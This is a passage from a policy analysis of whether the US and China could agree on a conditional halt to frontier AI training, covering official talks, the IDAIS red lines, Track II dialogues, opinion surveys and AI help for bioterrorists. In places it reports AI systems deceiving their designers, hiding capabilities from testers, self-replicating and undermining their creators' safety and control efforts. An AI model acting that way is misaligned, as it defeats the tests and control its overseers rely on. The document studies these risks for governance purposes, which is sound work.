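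Anyone drafting a halt trigger would face much the same questions. A grading of serious loss of control could later become the condition for a halt, and reports of real incidents would help experts judge whether the grading makes sense. But unlike a halt, reporting an incident lets a government's laboratories continue training, though the government gives up some information and perhaps some pride.

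Yuyuan Tantian also wanted the talks to be part of a wider international discussion with more countries. That fits China's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Li Qiang announced in July 2025 and China wants to base in Shanghai. The Trump administration opposes such a move. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. A conditional halt between two states would not need a world body, but inspectors or a shared testing institute might look to Kratsios like the start of one.

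### The exchange due in November

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said the coming meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

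The presidents met on November 19. According to the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The readout does not mention a session of the AI dialogue or an exchange of testing methods. Back in Washington the next day, Bessent spoke of an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, but the Chinese readout does not mention that understanding. AsiaOne's report of his interview does not mention a dialogue session either.

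On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column by Gilad Abiri on what the two countries should discuss next, still referred to the next dialogue as set for November. Officials may have met without announcing it, or either government may count the presidents' own conversation as the exchange. The public record indicates that the two leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but it does not show that their officials worked through the planned agenda.

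Abiri also argues that a channel for incidents is useful only after something has gone wrong, so the natural next subject is what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The exchange on testing that Bessent promised would have been a start. Such an exchange also matters for a halt, because two governments that have never compared their tests are unlikely to accept each other's results as a reason to stop.

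### From a listed risk to a fear

Official texts may reflect what a government wants others to believe more than what it fears. Every speech by a Chinese official that MIRI quotes had a foreign audience, at Davos, the United Nations or a Shanghai conference with foreign guests. TC260 published its first framework in both Chinese and English and presented it as a way to carry out Xi's 2023 proposal for global AI governance. China benefits from looking responsible while Washington rejects global rules, and talking about common dangers also helps it argue for a larger say in writing those rules.

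American documents may instead understate officials' fears. The Action Plan is subtitled *Winning the Race*, and its readers include companies and politicians who want fewer rules. An official worried about loss of control would have had good reason to put that worry under research on reliable defence systems. The lack of a heading on loss of control is therefore weak evidence that nobody in the administration fears it, and Bessent's remarks about runaway agents are some evidence of that fear.

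Taking part in talks is also weak evidence that a government intends to restrict AI, since it could attend only to learn about the other side. The former American officials in Chow's report recommended the AI dialogue because it would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

Translation adds another difficulty because Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. A Chinese framework for AI *anquan* can therefore cover a laboratory accident, a foreign cyberattack and a threat to the state. *Shikong*, the usual term for loss of control, is also broad. In 2025, TC260 used it both for AI that escapes human direction and for weapons knowledge that escapes the authorities' control. And when Chinese officials call a technology "controllable", they often mean that China can build and run it without foreign suppliers. Xi and Bessent could both sincerely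 favour human control of AI, with one thinking of the whole technology and the other of military operations. They might discover the difference only while drafting a treaty.

The best reply to these doubts is that some of the same language appears in documents not written mainly for foreign readers. In early 2024, TC260 issued technical requirements for companies that offer generative AI in China. It told developers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that deceive people, copy or modify themselves, or help make malicious software or biological and chemical weapons. Such a document is probably read mostly by engineers and regulators, so diplomacy is an unlikely reason for the wording. Biden's memorandum similarly gave named agencies deadlines for testing. Specialists in both governments therefore seem to take the biological danger seriously, and Chinese specialists also seem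 to take loss of control seriously.

Specialists do not decide whether to halt an industry, though, and the same technical requirements suggest what Chinese regulators put first. The requirements set a numerical test for forbidden content, much of it political. A company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and when its staff check a random sample of at least 1,000, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. Regulators draw on these requirements when they decide whether a chatbot may be released to the public. The requirements contain no question bank or pass mark for biological weapons or self-copying. The American memorandum ordered tests for such dangers but set no result at which a company would have to stop.

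## What American and Chinese experts have agreed in unofficial talks

Scientists from the two countries have been more specific than their governments about what should happen when a model proves dangerous. Their main forum is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started it in 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Russell teaches at Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu, founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. All four have signed each of the group's five statements.

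### Oxford, 2023

The group first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. It asked governments to define red lines, meaning things an AI system must never do or be able to do, and to require "immediate termination" of any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems would not cross these lines. The group also wanted governments to register powerful models and require independent audits, and it wanted companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Nineteen people signed, four of them from Chinese institutions, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

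Under this proposal, a regulator would shut down one dangerous system. Its developer could train another if the regulator was satisfied, and rivals abroad could carry on as before. Also, probably no one could shut down every copy of an open-weight model after thousands of people had downloaded it.

### The Beijing red lines, 2024

The Oxford group did not say what the red lines should be. In Beijing in March 2024, a larger group proposed five. The signatories included the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton; Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister; and senior figures from the Chinese AI developers Zhipu AI and ByteDance. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind signed.

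The World Economic Forum (2025) applies the term "red line" to both harmful uses of AI by people and harmful behaviour by AI systems. A halt trigger works best when it is tied to a capability, because a laboratory can test for a capability before anyone is harmed. The table sorts the red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on that basis.

| Red line | What it rules out | Kind | Could it start a training halt? |
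|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system able to copy or improve itself, or build an equal or better one, without a person's explicit approval and help | Capability | Yes, since testers can check for self-copying |
| Power seeking | Actions that "unduly" increase a system's power and influence | Behaviour | Not as written. Somebody would have to define "unduly" |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increasing the ability of "actors" to design weapons of mass destruction, or violating the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Capability, and a use in the case of a violation | Yes, if negotiators agree on what "substantially" means |
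| Cyberattacks | A system able to carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or similar harm | Capability | Testers could measure it, but both states want the skill |
| Deception | A system able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it would cross the other lines | Capability | Perhaps, but a model that has the skill may hide it |

The first red line may not cover the most likely route to self-improving AI, in which a company tells a model to help design its successor. The line only prohibits self-improvement without human approval, and the company's instruction counts as approval.

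The weapons line is broad because "actors" includes governments. The United States and China both employ nuclear weapons designers. Read literally, the line would forbid a model from helping them, and neither government is likely to sign that. Negotiators could avoid the problem by limiting the line to non-state actors.

A rule about deception would probably be most useful for judging the results of the other tests. For example, if inspectors caught a model hiding its skill in biology, the model could be counted as failing the biology test under the agreement.

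The Beijing group wanted governments to register training runs above a set size or capability. Countries would lose access to global markets if an international audit found their rules too weak. Developers, rather than regulators, would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. These measures aim to prevent anyone from building a dangerous system, but the group did not say whether other developers should stop training if someone built one anyway.

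### Venice and Shanghai, 2024 and 2025

In Venice in September 2024, the group came closer to proposing a conditional halt. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) suggested early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that indicate a model may be near a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing. For models above them, states could require independent experts to approve the developer's safety case, or argument that its system is safe, "prior to further training or deployment".

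If the experts refused, the developer would have to stop training that model. Its competitors could continue, however, including those in the other country.

The published copies of the Venice statement differ on what a safety case must contain. One requires a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. The version Gardels printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* requires developers to show "a low probability of harm". Neither gives a figure, so American and Chinese experts could examine the same model and reach opposite decisions.

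The Venice signatories also wanted research into ways for states to check each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs. The signatories included Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Zhipu AI, so by then the group had staff from a frontier company in each country.

The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 was about deception by AI systems. The signatories of its statement said that some existing systems already showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". According to IDAIS, they asked governments to require safety tests and monitoring from developers, the international community to set red lines that everyone can verify, and researchers to design systems to be safe from the start. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 people, including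 two staff members of CAICT, a research academy under China's industry ministry.

None of these requests was for a halt, although the signatories believed that existing systems were already showing something close to the behaviour the Beijing group had wanted to rule out 16 months earlier. They may have thought that no system had yet crossed the Beijing line, since it covers only a system that can deceive "consistently". But their response also suggests that people can easily keep discussing a red line after evidence appears that systems are approaching it. A red line meant to trigger a halt would need much more exact wording.

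### London, 2026: terrorists and criminals

In April 2026, the group met at the Royal Society in London and discussed cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors. The signatories argued that AI was letting less skilled people cause harm and increasing the harm they could cause. They expected non-state actors with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and thought some damage was already likely. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They mentioned loss of control only as a later danger, and said the problems in cybersecurity should serve as a warning of it.

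Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the statement in both languages. The statement recommends that governments and developers agree on thresholds for cyberattack capability. If a model crossed a threshold, its developer would have to test it and delay its release under a "legal compact" rather than a voluntary promise. For biology, the statement calls for better safeguards, government tests of uplift for experts and non-experts, and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. It also recommends that developers of open-weight models remove dangerous biological content from their training data. This is the closest the London proposals come to restricting training, though it would still allow the training run to go ahead.

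This choice of remedies weakens the case for making terrorism the trigger for a training halt. Terrorists cannot use a model that stays inside the laboratory unless somebody steals or leaks it, so delaying its release may remove most of the danger with much less disruption than stopping all frontier training. A model that escapes its developers' control, however, could do harm before anyone releases it. When the group shifted its focus from loss of control to misuse, it probably made its requests easier for governments to accept, but it also made a halt look less necessary.

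The statement names the United States and China as having a particular responsibility to coordinate, but its English and Chinese versions define non-state actors differently. The English definition covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and ability to misuse AI. The Chinese definition covers anyone acting without a government's authorisation. A private hacker working secretly for a government would seem to fit only the English definition. The versions also differ on the stakes, which are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in English but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese.

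### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

An older Track II dialogue brings together specialists in national security. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run it since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

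Most of the participants' agreements concern military uses of AI. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published shortly before the official talks of May 2024, reported agreement that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight. The two sides also agreed that people must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. These rules all govern how AI is used, so none would limit training.

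The Brookings team suggested that the official talks cover dangers to which both countries are vulnerable, such as AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, dams and power grids, and AI help with dangerous pathogens. In the 2026 collection, two contributors from CISS proposed ways to cooperate, but neither proposed a trigger for halting AI training. Xiao Qian suggested joint discussions of safety testing and better communication about major AI incidents. Sun Chenghao wanted the two countries to develop a common way of grading AI risks, and included loss of control and AI help for terrorist organisations among the risks they share.

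The two teams also write unofficial parallel glossaries, in which each side explains what it means by a term, and compare them instead of forcing a single definition. The American glossary, which Brookings (2024) began publishing that August and has since expanded, defines loss of control as people being unable to direct or oversee an AI system. The causes it lists include deception, self-improvement and self-replication, which are all in the Beijing red lines too.

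The entry on catastrophic risk shows why a definition may be no use as a trigger. To qualify, an event must permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a nation's population, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or liveable environment unusable. Twenty per cent is nearly 70 million people in the United States and about 280 million in China. An AI-assisted epidemic that killed a million Americans would not meet the population threshold.

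R. David Edelman, an American participant, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". In his view, both countries clearly worry about biological and cyber capabilities reaching non-state actors. His seven years in the talks make his account useful, though he also noted that the talks leave governments with "total deniability".

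CISS found a similar pattern in four dialogues with European experts that it ran in 2024 and 2025 with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation group in Geneva. The participants agreed on a list of military risks, including unreliable systems, people trusting AI advice too much, and decisions happening too fast for careful judgement. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a scenario in which an AI system misidentifies a civilian ship, much like the reported American near-miss with a Chinese cargo ship. The experts recommended sharing information and slowing down AI-assisted decisions. Halting frontier training would do little to prevent such accidents, which can happen with ordinary models.

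### Two papers on where to cooperate

The comparison of 44 policy and company documents by Siddiqui and colleagues is a partial check on the dialogues, because it left out international declarations and focused on what each country's institutions tell domestic audiences. Researchers read the documents in their original languages and labelled passages by the risk or policy they discussed. Two authors then graded each overlap as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team did not formally measure how consistently the researchers labelled the passages.

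The finding of at least moderate overlap on nearly every risk is weaker than it sounds, because a "moderate" overlap could still include notable differences. One of the strong overlaps was on telling users enough about AI systems, a concern that gives little reason to stop training. The documents also date from April 2024 or earlier, and the American side relied heavily on a Biden executive order that Trump has since revoked.

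Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of technical safety research rivals could safely do together. They assessed four areas against four dangers: cooperation might advance AI everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. They reasoned from the technical details of each area and from past cooperation, so their results are judgements rather than measurements. They judged research on verification and on shared protocols most suitable for cooperation.

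Tests of a model's biological, chemical or nuclear weapons skills are harder to share, because they can contain sensitive information about the weapons. This complicates a halt trigger based on biological uplift, which needs both governments to trust the same kind of result. They might agree on details of the procedure, such as the number of volunteers and the required change in their success rate, while each kept its laboratory tasks secret. But then each would have to trust that the other's tasks were hard enough.

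### How much the agreement proves

The participants in these talks chose to attend, and many were already worried about AI. The same four founders signed all five IDAIS statements, so the statements are not independent samples of expert opinion. The two papers also involve people from the dialogues. Saad Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, and signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. Bengio and Robert Trager, another regular signatory, co-wrote the paper by Bucknall and colleagues.

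The Chinese participants seem to have had better access to their government than the Americans had to theirs. After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' report, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). They met senior officials again after the Shanghai meeting. IDAIS describes no similar meeting in Washington. CISS also does research for Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry. This lets its experts pass on ideas, but may also discourage them from moving far from official policy.

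Unofficial talks do not guarantee that official ones will go well. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks had been going for more than four years when the Biden administration held its one AI dialogue with China. Ryan Hass, who took part in the unofficial talks for Brookings, called the official dialogue "shambolic" because the two sides arrived unprepared and with different expectations.

Some ideas from the unofficial talks later appeared in official texts, though the evidence that the talks influenced those texts is mostly weak. Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, which mentions catastrophic harm from misuse and loss of control. The Oxford scientists had raised the same dangers, but they published their statement only the day before the summit opened, when diplomats had probably settled most of the text. The gap was similarly short for China's Global AI Governance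 Action Plan, released in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The scientists signed a statement that same month at a separate meeting on the sidelines of the conference, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*.

It is more plausible that the Beijing red lines influenced a government statement. The scientists wrote of AI copying or improving itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reported that two months later, ministers in Seoul warned of systems acting "without explicit human approval or permission", and of AI helping non-state actors with biological and chemical weapons. The similar wording suggests a link, but both groups could have taken it from a common source. The United States signed the Seoul statement, but China is not on the list of signatories in the UK government's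 *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

The rule that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons is the best evidence that unofficial talks may have influenced the two governments. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams, who wanted their work to help the governments, agreed on it before official AI talks began, and Biden and Xi adopted the same principle in November 2024. Influence is plausible, but neither government has credited the dialogue, and both could easily have reached the principle by themselves. Neither government was eager to use AI in the way the rule restricts, so its adoption is weak evidence of how they would receive a proposal to stop training.

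## Surveys of experts and the public in both countries

Surveys might show how common these fears are beyond the experts who agreed on them in the unofficial talks, but the evidence is very uneven. Pollsters have asked Americans about AI and human survival many times, while the main Chinese survey on the subject covers students at two universities. No large survey of AI researchers seems to report answers about catastrophe separately for the two countries.

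### The American public

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on September 30, found that 73 per cent were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival, with 38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, gives the question as "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?"

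Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is probably right, but many of them may think the risk is small, since people can be somewhat concerned about a house fire without expecting one. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, and only 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In another 2026 survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41 per cent were concerned.

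It is also hard to say how much the fear has grown. In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about AI causing the end of the human race, and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. The later figure of 73 per cent comes from a poll that worded the question differently and found its respondents in a different way. YouGov uses a panel that people sign up for, and Roser leaves such polls out because they can be badly wrong. In one of them, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 per cent when Pew Research Center asked a panel it had recruited at random.

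Pew's own trend data are more reliable, though they measure general mood about AI rather than fear of catastrophe. In June 2026, 52 per cent of 3,488 adults surveyed were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Roser calculates that the ratio of the first group to the second has risen from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one.

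*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. The centre interviewed 2,140 American adults from a randomly recruited panel on September 24–28, 2026. Of these, 64 per cent said AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 per cent said too slowly. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found 63 per cent saying too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly.

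Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on the alternatives a poll offers. Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 per cent chose to slow down. Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that called for a pause in 2023, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove their systems are safe. Many people who prefer slowing down would presumably accept a pause if the only alternative were to carry on. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

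None of these questions describes a conditional halt, though some of Quinnipiac's 47 per cent might well accept one. The closest wording is in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, where 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show it is controllable. But the institute campaigns for AI safety, and people tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, so actual support is probably lower.

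Quinnipiac also asked which danger worried people more. Fifty-two per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting by themselves. "Humans" could mean companies, criminals or governments as well as terrorists, so the result doesn't clearly favour terrorism over loss of control as a trigger. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) also grouped different dangers together. In September 2025, 63 per cent of 2,000 adults expected dangerous uses of AI within a few years, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". Respondents worried only about blackmail, or about the Pentagon's use of AI, would also have said yes.

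### Students and online volunteers in China

In April 2024, Nick Corvino and Boshen Li surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the two most prestigious universities in China. They recruited through online forums open only to current students and paid each respondent up to 20 yuan, about $2.80. According to Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, they asked how worried the students were that "machines with AI could eventually pose a threat to the human race". Seventeen per cent agreed that there was such a threat, 64 per cent disagreed, and the rest were neutral or unsure. (The question was about worry but the answers were degrees of agreement, so a student who thought the threat real but distant might have chosen either.)

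When the same students ranked the risks of AI, surveillance received the most first-choice votes and existential risk the second most, ahead of misinformation and inequality. Sixty-one per cent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

An older survey reached a wider but unrepresentative group. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, reports an online survey of 566 people from most Chinese provinces about the open letter calling for a six-month pause. Ninety-two per cent already knew about "giant AI models", far more than would be expected among the general public of any country in early 2023. Corvino and Li report that 27 per cent supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and 6 per cent supported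 pausing all research on large models. But 91 per cent wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance when large models provide services to society.

*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) asked people in Germany and China to rate a long list of statements about AI. Every Chinese participant who rated the statement that criminals could misuse AI gave it the highest risk score. AI surpassing human intelligence scored 40 per cent. This is only weak evidence that Chinese respondents fear misuse more than runaway AI. Such unanimity usually means that few people rated the statement, and crime covers fraud as well as mass murder.

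### Questions that both countries have answered

Corvino and Li modelled their questions mainly on a poll of 2,444 American adults that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ran online in April 2023, so a few of the results can be compared directly.

| Question | Tsinghua and Peking students, 2024 | American adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A pause in AI development (six months or more in the Chinese survey) | 35% for, 43% against | 51% for, 25% against |
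| Worry in daily life about AI's effects on one's own life | 49% somewhat or not at all worried, 31% worried | 72% worried little or not at all |
| AI one day more intelligent than people | 50% agreed | 67% thought it at least moderately likely |
| Most likely causes of human extinction | AI lowest on the list | AI lowest on a similar list |

The students were clearly less supportive of a pause. Part of the gap may be because American respondents were told that some technology leaders had signed the open letter. Both groups also ranked AI below nuclear war, climate change and pandemics as a cause of extinction, or last on a very similar list. In 2023 and 2024, the two countries may therefore have been closer in their views of catastrophic AI risk than their general attitudes toward AI suggested.

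The question about daily life allows the closest comparison, because Corvino and Li copied the American wording exactly. On this question, the Chinese students were more worried than the Americans. Twenty per cent of the students were neutral or unsure, but even if all of them had chosen the unworried answers, the unworried share would be 69 per cent, below the American 72. Students about to look for jobs may have more reason to worry than adults in general, but the result does not fit the usual view that Americans worry more about AI than Chinese people do.

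The evidence that the Chinese public is more optimistic about AI than the American public comes mostly from general attitude surveys. In a 2022 Ipsos survey cited by Corvino and Li, 78 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, from June 2026, found that 35 per cent of Americans thought AI's impact on society was negative today and 10 per cent thought it positive. These surveys measure overall attitudes to AI, so someone who expects cheaper medicine and a 5 per cent chance of disaster might reasonably answer both positively.

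That difference was large among the students, of whom 80 per cent thought AI would do more good than harm and 85 per cent wanted the government to regulate it. *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China* (Soo, 2018) gives an older example, a survey of 8,000 people by China's state broadcaster and the technology company Tencent. Seventy-six per cent saw some forms of AI as a threat to their privacy, at a time when many observers thought Chinese people cared little about privacy.

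The students' 17 per cent and Quinnipiac's 73 are not directly comparable. The surveys were taken more than two years apart, during a period of rapid progress in AI. The students are young, highly educated and live in Beijing, while Quinnipiac polled adults of all ages. Students could also choose a neutral answer, whereas Quinnipiac's total included people who were only mildly concerned. Even a broader Chinese sample could be skewed, since online panels in China tend to overrepresent city dwellers with good educations and incomes, who may have the most to gain from AI. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of opinion surveys, also warns against generalising from the countries that researchers study most.

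Translation matters less in this survey than it might seem, because Corvino and Li tried to write questions that would draw the same answers in either language. "Transformative AI" has no natural Chinese equivalent, so they used the common Chinese phrase for "frontier AI".

Self-censorship is harder to rule out. The answers were anonymous, but students had to give a WeChat account name to be paid. Corvino and Li thought the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States were the most political, and the students' answers to both mostly matched their government's position. The questions on extinction and a pause look less political, but the Chinese government treats AI as central to economic growth, and a cautious student might have thought optimism was the safer answer there too. If so, the survey understates fear by an unknown amount.

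### AI researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers suggests that few of them worry most about catastrophe. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a survey emailed in June and July 2024 to people who had published AI papers. Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and the research team sorted the answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6 per cent. Alignment and control, meaning whether AI follows human values and stays under human control, made up 4.0 per cent, existential risk 3.4 per cent, and international competition or conflict 0.2 per cent.

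An earlier survey seems to show the opposite. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of them put the probability at 5 per cent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which objects to the framing. O'Donovan and colleagues also object, because they think the question treats researchers as if they had a special ability to predict the future and hides how uncertain they are.

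The two results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. A government deciding whether to halt training has to weigh expected harm against expected gain. The probability, if anyone can estimate it, is more useful for this than a list of top worries, which gives little information about either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that 78 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is consistent with both results.

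None of these results are reported separately for China and the United States. Of the researchers who told O'Donovan and colleagues where they worked, roughly 940 (25 per cent) were in the United States and roughly 300 (8 per cent) were in China. If the researchers in China answered like everyone else, only about ten of them would have named existential risk, too few to support much of a comparison. The survey was also in English and went to people who publish in English, so it probably missed many Chinese engineers in industry.

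The views of AI risk specialists in the two countries are even harder to compare. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. Of the 211 participants who gave a region, 91 were in North America and 17 were in all of Asia.

There has been at least one survey of Chinese students and scholars in AI-related fields, which the Beijing-based Center for Long-term AI published in 2023. Corvino and Li report that 76 per cent thought "strong AI", which includes human-level AI and superintelligence, was achievable, though most did not expect it before 2050. These results don't show whether respondents feared it.

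### From public fear to a government's decision

American voters can punish politicians who ignore their concerns about AI. In early 2026, 65 per cent of US adults, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, sees "real potential rewards" for whichever party persuades the public that it has the right approach, ScienceBlog reported.

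So far public fear seems too weak to force a decision. In the poll that Jain reports, only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their two most important issues. Twenty-five per cent of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list, and only about 2 per cent thought extinction likely and included it. Roughly 1 in 14 of those who expected extinction therefore made AI a priority, compared with about 1 in 18 of everyone else, so expecting extinction apparently makes almost no difference to what people want politicians to work on.

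It is also unclear whom worried voters would reward. Labow reports that, shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump was handling the issue, but that he continued to resist a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage.

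The public appears less attached to that race than Trump is. In the same poll, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. A joint halt would partly answer Trump's objection, since China would stop too, but neither poll included a question about one. The closest question comes from a 2023 AI Policy Institute poll, reported by Corvino and Li, in which 59 per cent of voters favoured an agreement with China to ban AI in drone warfare. In another of the institute's polls that year, 71 per cent of adults disapproved of the American chip designer Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China, so Americans may like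 the idea of a deal but still not trust China with the hardware.

Chinese leaders do not face competitive national elections, and workers cannot form independent unions, so the public has fewer ways to make its fears known to them. The New York Times' *Where Are China’s A.I. Doomers?* reported that censors had removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and that state media had compared taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to the Luddite movement, whose members smashed machines in nineteenth-century England. Because the government cares so much about social stability, it might respond to widespread fear of AI by regulating the technology, but it might also suppress the discussion, which would be easier than stopping training.

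How experts' fears could influence policy is better documented. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how, after the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety, a group of well-connected Chinese experts built the China AI Safety and Development Association as a body that could discuss frontier risks with foreigners and still suit domestic politics. Some of the experts it elevated seem sincerely worried about catastrophe. In China, then, the opinions most likely to influence a decision on a halt belong to a small group that surveys have barely reached. Carnegie also describes AI safety as only a potential priority for Chinese policy, secondary to faster economic growth.

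## AI help for terrorists seeking mass-casualty weapons, and its value to states

The two governments' stated fears are most alike on biological and chemical weapons, so AI help for terrorists seeking them is the obvious first candidate for a halt trigger. An attack with such a weapon could harm both countries, neither government would gain from arming the attackers, and AI models may spread the ability to carry out such an attack to people neither government controls.

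### Why both governments might fear it

A contagious disease released in Chicago could reach Shanghai within days, so the Chinese government has a reason to fear an American model that helps terrorists attack Americans with one. Chemical weapons and toxins mostly harm people near the place of release, so Beijing might treat a chemical attack on Chicago as an American problem. The shared fear is therefore mainly about contagious disease, and a trigger that covered mass-casualty weapons in general would include some dangers that the two countries do not really share.

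Helping terrorists get such a weapon also seems to offer little benefit to either government. Governments do arm violent groups abroad, but usually with weapons whose effects stay abroad. The main complication is that a government might be able to deny its role. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of a virus that already circulates in nature, so investigators would struggle to tell a deliberate release from an ordinary outbreak. A government that expected to escape blame might be more tempted to help, but the epidemic could still reach its own cities.

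Once a model can help with such an attack, that ability could spread quickly. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, contrasts AI with nuclear arsenals, which a handful of states keep in known places under chains of command. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers use many companies' models, Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. Many Chinese models are open-weight, and nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it.

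Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another, adds to the problem. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of covertly distilling its Claude models, and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. In Anthropic's own experiments, a model distilled from a frontier model could gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little biology, and the original model's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making the accusation, but the experimental result is plausible because general reasoning skill helps with nearly every task.

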